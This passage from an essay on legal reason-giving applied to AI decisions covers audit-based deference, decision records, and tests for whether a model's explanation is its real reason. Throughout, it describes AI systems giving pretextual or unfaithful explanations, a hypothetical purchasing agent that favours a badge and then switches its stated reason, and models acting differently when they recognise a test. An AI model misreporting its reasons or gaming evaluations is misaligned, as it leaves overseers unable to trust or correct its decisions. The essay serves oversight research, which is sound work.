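Caputo doubts that courts should ask agencies for better explanations. Requiring an agency to explain an AI-assisted decision in the traditional way, Caputo argues, "invites *post hoc* rationalization" and shows only that the agency can tell a good story about what the system produced. Caputo's three-part proposal would instead have courts check whether the agency has tested the system properly.

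The first is a "Model and System Dossier", which the agency would add to the administrative record whenever it adopted an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. It would describe what the system does, whether a person reviews every output, what data it learned from and how accurate it is for different groups. It would also cover attempts to make the system fail, plans for monitoring it, every change to it, the official responsible, and anything the vendor keeps secret. The agency would have to list the explanations the system can produce and their known limitations. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a long dossier, while one that sorts mail would need little or nothing.

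The second part deals with updates, because replacing a model may change an agency's policy without anyone having decided to change it. Caputo would require the agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever a change significantly altered the results, the factors behind them, the treatment of particular groups or the basic design of the system. Suppose a model that judged disability claims mainly on work history starts to rely on medical evidence. Even if it approves the same share of claims, applicants need to know, because they should now send different documents.

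Caputo suggests detecting such a shift by running the old and new versions on the same test cases and comparing their internal activations. But almost any retraining will change some activations, so someone would still have to decide whether the difference mattered. A more direct test would be to change the work history in the test cases and see how each version's decisions change.

Under the third part, "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier and tested and monitored its system, and independent auditors had verified this. Challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors had missed. An agency that skipped the audit would face more skeptical review. Caputo would divide the auditing among units inside agencies, outside bodies such as inspectors general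 and the Government Accountability Office, and a central office for the most consequential systems.

Caputo thinks agencies already have too much procedure, and this proposal adds more. Caputo responds that an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions, and that checking an AI's work generally takes less effort than producing it. But Caputo says the proposal will have failed if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the models, because the dossier will then be one more layer of paperwork.

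### Can an audit justify one person's refusal?

Suppose a federal agency uses a model to decide 10,000 applications for boathouse permits, and auditors find that 97% of the decisions were correct. Of the 300 errors, 200 were wrongful refusals and 100 were permits that should not have been granted. The model refused 2,000 people in total, so 10% of its refusals were wrong, more than three times the overall error rate.

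Suppose 40 applicants, including Dana Ruiz, proposed to build on stilts. The model refused them all, but 30 should have received permits. Ruiz's refusal is then 75% likely to be wrong, but correcting all 30 mistakes would raise the model's accuracy only from 97% to 97.3%. Caputo wants auditors to break their results down by group and type of case, which could expose the problem if they thought to check applications involving stilts. If they did not, Ruiz would have to discover the pattern in other people's applications while the court presumed the system was sound.

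The audit may be an excellent reason to use the model, especially if human officers make more mistakes, but it is not a reason to refuse Ruiz. She can't learn from it what was wrong with her application, so she can't dispute the finding or change her plans.

Caputo writes that people whom an agency turns down should learn the actual reasons, not a justification meant to discourage appeals. The agency should check the explanation's citations against the file, and test its claims about what mattered by seeing how the system treats similar cases. Requiring the actual reasons brings back the problem of whether the AI's explanations are faithful, which deference to audit was supposed to avoid, but these checks give the agency a way to test them.

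The problem is more serious when the law requires balancing than when it sets a fixed rule. If the law forbids any boathouse below a certain flood line, and the survey puts Ruiz's plot below it, an officer can confirm the refusal without knowing how the model reached it. If the law tells the agency to balance flood risk against the owner's interests, confirming that the site floods doesn't show that the refusal was right or that flooding was the reason for it. Audits are also weaker in these cases, because experts may disagree about the right answers to score the model against. A single national decision, such as the ozone limit, can't be audited this way because there is no set of similar decisions to average over.

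### What a record of the decision should contain

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a standard for the record of each decision, whether a person or a machine made it. Someone with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. The answers below are invented for Ruiz's case.

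| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert or ask for? | Ruiz applied to build a boathouse on her plot |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | Two flood surveys disagree |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The application and both surveys |
| Who or what decided? | A model recommended refusal, and a named officer reviewed the file and agreed |
| Which rule applied, and how? | No building below the flood line; the officer preferred the newer survey |
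| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | Refusal of this design on this plot |
| What does the result not establish? | That Ruiz may not build on higher ground |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No later survey contradicts the newer one |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The measurement, yes; the choice between surveys was a judgment |
| How can someone challenge it? | By sending new survey evidence to the appeals office |

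Brandes distinguishes four properties of a record: whether it has the required parts, whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. General-purpose software can check only the first, and a basic format check does even that poorly. Brandes tested one on 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with a single planted defect. It caught every version that lacked a required section and none of the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge were all blank. Brandes's stricter checks catch such gaps, and one flags a record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

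Brandes also examined 25 real statements that online platforms issued to explain why they had restricted content or accounts, as European Union law requires. In 18, the platform wrote nothing about why the item broke the rule. On a stricter reading, the number was 24. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades. Brandes does not claim that a record answering all ten questions would satisfy any law.

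A false record can pass all of these checks. The letters canceling the humanities grants named McDonald as the decision-maker, and a program that checked only whether a letter named somebody would have accepted them. Brandes writes that a reader needs evidence from outside a record to establish whether it is true, such as a second record by someone the decision-maker does not control. In the humanities case, that evidence included an email McDonald sent Fox the day before most of the cancellations, in which he wrote that "it's your decision".

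## Which legal tests carry over to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes legal reason-giving as a "blueprint" for overseeing AI systems that people cannot fully understand. It suggests that such systems might stay safe if they had to give legally valid justifications, even where people could no longer supervise each action. The argument for borrowing from the courts has three premises:

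1. A supervisor of an AI system is in much the same position as a court reviewing an agency, because neither can easily make the decision again.
2. Reviewing reasons helps courts to catch bad decisions and false reasons, or deters officials from producing them.
3. Whatever makes this work with officials is also present with AI systems.

Reviewing an AI's reasons is similar to reviewing an agency's, but courts defer to agencies partly because Congress gave them the choice. Nobody has given an AI system a right to choose, and a manager who dislikes its recommendation can overrule it. One justification for the *Chenery* rule, protecting delegated power, therefore does not apply to AI. The rule is still useful for stopping a decision-maker from changing its stated reasons later.

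Judicial review catches some false reasons, but others can pass hard-look review, and there is little evidence on whether review makes agencies more honest. Courts have exposed false reasons mainly through internal documents, as in the census case, and through comparisons, as in the jury cases.

The third premise is the weakest. Legal tests give the reviewer evidence and put pressure on officials, who dislike being reversed, embarrassed or prosecuted. The evidence can carry over to AI, and some of it is easier to get, but most of the pressure cannot carry over.

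### A purchasing agent recommends a supplier

Suppose a hospital uses a language model agent that searches catalogs and recommends what to buy. The agent is comparing two suppliers of surgical gloves. Northgate delivered 97% of its orders on time last year and Delmar 95%, but Delmar charges 8% less. The agent recommends Northgate and explains that Northgate is more reliable.

The developer had trained the agent by asking evaluators to score its practice recommendations. The evaluators were busy and tended to give higher scores when the agent picked a company with the catalog's "Top Supplier" badge, which goes to whoever sells the most. Northgate has the badge, so the agent may have learned to favor it.

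Real AI agents respond to badges. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site that showed eight products at a time and randomly assigned badges to them. For a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate to about 24% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment measured choices, so it does not show where the preference for badged products came from or whether the agents' explanations mentioned it.

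### Checking the reason and holding the agent to it

The hospital's purchasing manager can start with a quality check, as in hard-look review, by comparing the explanation with the delivery figures and looking for anything the agent ignored, such as Delmar's lower price. This would catch a misread figure. But 97% is higher than 95%, so the explanation passes whether the agent cared about deliveries or the badge.

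The manager would learn more by asking what would happen if Delmar fixed the stated problem. Arunkumar had AI judges assess explanations of why rule-based systems had refused people's requests. When he asked judges whether the reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation, including many that would have led to another refusal if the person had acted on them. When he asked a strong judge whether acting on the explanation would work, it was much better at spotting these. Arunkumar could work out the right answer exactly because he knew the rules, but the manager doesn't know the agent's rules and would have to experiment.

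She can also hold the agent to the reason it gave at the time. Suppose she discovers that the catalog had swapped the two delivery figures, so Delmar is the more punctual supplier. When she tells the agent, it replies that Northgate's gloves are thicker. Under the contemporaneous-reasons rule, the agent cannot defend its original recommendation by citing thickness, and it has to decide again with the right figures. The change of story is also a warning sign, as it was in the *Reeves* employment case. But she cannot use the rule to determine whether reliability ever affected the recommendation.

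The rule needs two changes before it suits an AI. First, the hospital would have to save every run. An agency that loses in court may spend years on a new decision, but the agent can produce one in seconds, so an employee who wanted Northgate could run the agent 20 times and keep the first explanation that passed. Second, if the agent later writes that the badge influenced it, the manager should investigate this but not accept it as a justification. Ignoring it could repeat the result in *Ermakov*, where an English court refused to hear what may have been the true reason.

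### Keeping a complete record

Brandes takes from administrative law the requirement that a decision's grounds be legible from what existed at the time of the decision. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want a much broader record. They start from English administrative law, which they say has no general duty to give reasons. English courts mostly examine the process, including whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and her co-authors would therefore document why an organization acquired a system, how developers built it, how people use it and what happens afterwards.

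For the gloves, the record would include the hospital's instructions, the model version, the catalog pages as the agent saw them, the files it opened, its written reasoning and, ideally, the evaluators' scores. The version matters because an update can change the decision-maker. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top between a preview and the official release.

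If the agent never opened the delivery figures, the record would seriously undermine its explanation. If it saw both the figures and the badge, the record could not show which one mattered. The hospital might not get the evaluators' scores either, since the developer holds them and may treat them as a trade secret. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that too much information can make a process harder to understand. Lawyers in the census case had a reason to read 12,000 pages of internal documents, but a hospital is unlikely to read that much about gloves.

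### Moving the badge

The manager can then change one detail and ask again, which no court can do with an official. She moves the badge from Northgate to Delmar and leaves everything else the same. She runs each version 100 times because a model may answer differently each time.

Suppose the agent recommends Northgate 90 times with the original catalog, 30 times with the badge moved, and 80 times with the delivery figures swapped. Moving the badge changes the rate by 60 points, and swapping the figures changes it by only 10. The stated reason is partly genuine but accounts for little of the choice. The agent would still have made at most 30 of the original 90 recommendations with the badge moved, so at least 60, or two thirds, depended on the badge. The manager still cannot tell whether the recommendation she received was one of those.

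She also had to suspect the badge. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this step. A language model reads a small sample of cases and suggests features that might affect the decision. A program then edits hundreds or thousands of cases to add or remove each feature, and tests whether the decisions shift more than chance would explain. It reports only the features that pass this test and that the model being tested seldom cited as reasons.

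The researchers tested seven models this way on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. Religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A manager who read only one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong with it.

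The method can still miss a feature that no model suggests. It can also miss one of two influences, such as Northgate's badge and its place at the top of the page, if either would be enough on its own.

### Deciding when to look further

Rerunning a model is far less burdensome and intrusive than questioning an official, so the manager does not need a strong showing of bad faith first. She could test a random one in every 50 purchases, even if she has no suspicion of bad faith.

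Some inquiries would still be burdensome, such as demanding the developer's training records or hiring a specialist to examine the model's activations. The manager could reserve these for cases with warning signs: the explanation relies on a file the agent never opened, the reason changes from run to run, or an irrelevant edit reverses the choice. She can detect all of these without deciding whether the agent meant to mislead her.

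| Test | What it could reveal about the gloves | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality check | The delivery figures do not support the choice | The badge, if reliability is a defensible reason |
| Fixed reason | The agent switches to thickness when reliability fails | Whether reliability ever mattered |
| Complete record | The agent saw the badge and never opened the delivery figures | How much anything it did see affected the choice |
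| Comparator | The choice follows the badge more than the delivery figures | Influences nobody thought to change |
| Trigger for deeper inquiry | Which purchases deserve a more expensive investigation | A false reason that produces no warning signs |

### Why bad faith is a poor test

A model may give a false reason because it cannot accurately report the real one. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo. They gave each character random weights for five features, so Macbeth might care a lot about ceiling height and dislike natural light. The model saw examples of the choices but never the weights.

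When the researchers asked the trained model how heavily it weighed each feature, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it actually used, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The original GPT-4o, without this training, scored only 0.10, so the trained model was not just guessing what people usually like. Its reports were informative but often wrong, even though nothing in the experiment rewarded it for lying. A second round of training, on examples of accurate reports, raised the correlation to 0.74.

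Some misreports look much more like pretexts. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again sparing the women. A prosecutor who applied a stated reason for striking jurors to one sex but not the other would probably lose a *Batson* challenge. But in predictions of people's incomes, education and occupation were the main sources of misleading explanations, while sex and race made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the important facts, and were not trying to hide social bias.

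A supervisor can act on the mismatch without determining the agent's intent. If the badge caused the agent's choice, the hospital may have overpaid for gloves whether or not the agent concealed anything. Intent would affect what the supervisor should do next, because a system that was hiding its reasons might also try to defeat the next test.

### What courts have that supervisors often lack

In court, the losing side has a motive to find flaws in the agency's reasons. Delmar has the same motive but will probably never see the agent's explanation. The hospital could send Delmar the explanation and invite a reply, which might be worthwhile for a large contract. For a small contract, the hospital could ask a second model to argue for Delmar. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers. But a second model trained in a similar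 way might also give badges too much weight and fail to object.

Officials who lie under oath also risk prosecution, although the Justice Department declined to prosecute Secretary Ross. The nearest equivalent for a model is retraining, which changes its behavior directly. But if developers penalize the false explanations they catch, the model may learn to write ones that go undetected.

A federal judge is independent of the agency and can rule against it without losing the job. The people who check an AI system often work for the company that sells it, or for a manager who promised it would save money. An outside auditor can correct this. The lack of adversaries and penalties is harder to fix, because both depend on influencing what people want.

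### When the reviewer knows less and the decisions multiply

Judges can review technical decisions partly because other experts will testify when an argument is wrong. If an AI system were far more capable than anyone available to check it, it could argue for either of two choices without any reviewer finding a flaw, and checking the quality of its arguments would be almost useless.

Comparators would work better, because a reviewer who cannot judge a design for a chemical plant can still see that it changes when someone edits the supplier's name. But she needs some knowledge to interpret less obvious results. If the design changes when the humidity rises by 1%, that may be a flaw or an insight. A capable system might also recognize the edited version as a test. The later versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied behaved quite differently depending on what they believed their grader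 wanted.

Nobody could read a million explanations from a purchasing agent. Caputo suggests that AI overseers could examine every decision another system makes, since running an extra copy costs little, and pass the difficult ones to people. Someone would then have to check the overseers. However, a large number of decisions makes patterns easier to see. Nobody would notice an effect of 3.7 percentage points in a single purchase, but over 20,000 purchases it would change about 740 of them.

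### Are human minds any less opaque?

Some writers think these worries hold AI to a standard that people have never met. Caputo calls human minds "true black boxes". An examiner who refuses a disability claim may not know why she refused it, and a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot report what influenced their judgments. Caputo points out that researchers can at least inspect a model's internal workings. They might one day find a pattern of activity that indicates pretext, or evidence that a model actually considered an alternative proposed in a public comment.

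Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, defend what they call the universal inscrutability argument. They argue that because nobody knows in mechanical detail how brains or language models reach legal decisions, there is no reason to demand more explanation from one than from the other. In their view, the law requires an institution to justify its decision, not to explain what happened in an individual official's head. If a model can justify a decision as well as a person can, its lack of motives does not matter.

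An experiment with federal judges gives this view some support. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked judges to decide a simulated war crimes appeal, varying a weak precedent and legally irrelevant personal details about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the personal details. A follow-up, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), tested 299 judges from seven countries and also found no effect of precedent.

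In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the original experiment with GPT-4o and found that precedent affected it strongly. The human judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant factors, according to University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. Only 31 judges took part in the original study, and one simulated case cannot show that models generally give truer reasons than judges. The study does show that a comparator test can reveal when professional judges omit from their reasons factors that influenced them. Because the researchers gave different versions of the case to different judges, the test reveals a tendency in the group but not why any particular judge ruled as he did.

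The legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi, whom Slosser and Olsen quote at length, take the opposing view. They accept that nobody can read a brain, but deny that this makes people black boxes in the sense that matters to law. People ask each other for reasons all the time, usually accept the answers as revealing, and judge the decision by them.

Psychologists have found that this trust is often justified. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine features, then asked how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. People described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice. The home choices were easy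 to describe, though, because about half the participants relied on a single feature. Earlier studies typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, an article on how parents choose schools.

GPT-4o's 0.54 falls within that range, although the tasks were too different to compare directly. Models' explanations of their own behavior also seem to contain some information that outsiders' explanations lack. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

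Neither people nor models are completely opaque. The inscrutability argument is right that it would be unfair to reject an AI because its explanations are imperfect, but its conclusion that only the quality of the justification matters is less convincing. That conclusion is close to Murray's position on agencies and has the same weakness: a justification that played no part in one decision is a poor guide to the next. In the census case, the Supreme Court did not accept the Commerce Department's respectable argument as a substitute for the Secretary's reasons.

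People's hidden reasons are also more familiar than a model's. Anyone reviewing an official knows to look for money, ambition and grudges, but few would suspect that a buyer chose a product for its position on a web page. Allouah and colleagues found that moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to pick it, and that telling agents to ignore position barely helped. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared 17 models with human shoppers and found the models more easily influenced by every kind of cue it tested. A supervisor therefore has worse intuitions about a model than about a colleague, but can run better experiments on the model.

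### Which purposes can a machine's explanation serve?

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: making decisions better and fairer, helping people challenge them, respecting people's autonomy, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. In their view, only the last purpose suits an AI's explanations.

Agencies are required to give reasons partly to improve their decisions, but this effect depends mainly on pressure that does not apply to a model. Writing out its reasoning can still improve a model's answer, but only if the model does so before answering.

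**Challenging a decision.** To contest a refusal or do better next time, a person needs to know the real reason for it. The legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen call after-the-fact AI explanations "insincere" because they offer a plausible reason that may not be the real one. Nicholson Price, reviewing their work for the legal scholarship site Jotwell in 2025, gives the example of a prisoner who is denied parole and cannot tell what to change. Even a true reason may not help. In Arunkumar's experiment, 37% of the explanations that fully stated a correct reason left out so much that a person who fixed everything cited would still have been refused.

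Wasserman Rozen and colleagues wrote in 2023, mainly about charts and statistics that ordinary people could not read. Later evidence is more favorable to explanations. Mayne and colleagues asked AI predictors to guess how a model would answer a slightly altered question, with and without the model's explanation of its original answer. They measured the share of the predictors' mistakes that the explanations removed. For example, if predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations removed 9 of every 30 mistakes, or 30%. Across 18 models, the figure ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help people predict a model's answers, though the size of the benefit depends on how researchers alter the question.

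Giving someone a reason shows respect by treating her as a person who can understand and argue, not just as someone to be managed. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a machine can show this respect, but leave the question open. An official who checks a model's reason, adopts it and is willing to defend it could probably show that respect on the institution's behalf.

**Authority.** Language models are very good at making a decision seem legitimate, even when it is wrong. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. The danger is that an explanation can make a decision seem legitimate without serving any of the other purposes of giving reasons. Delmar's managers might accept a polite paragraph about reliability, spend a year improving their deliveries, and then lose the next order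 because of the badge.
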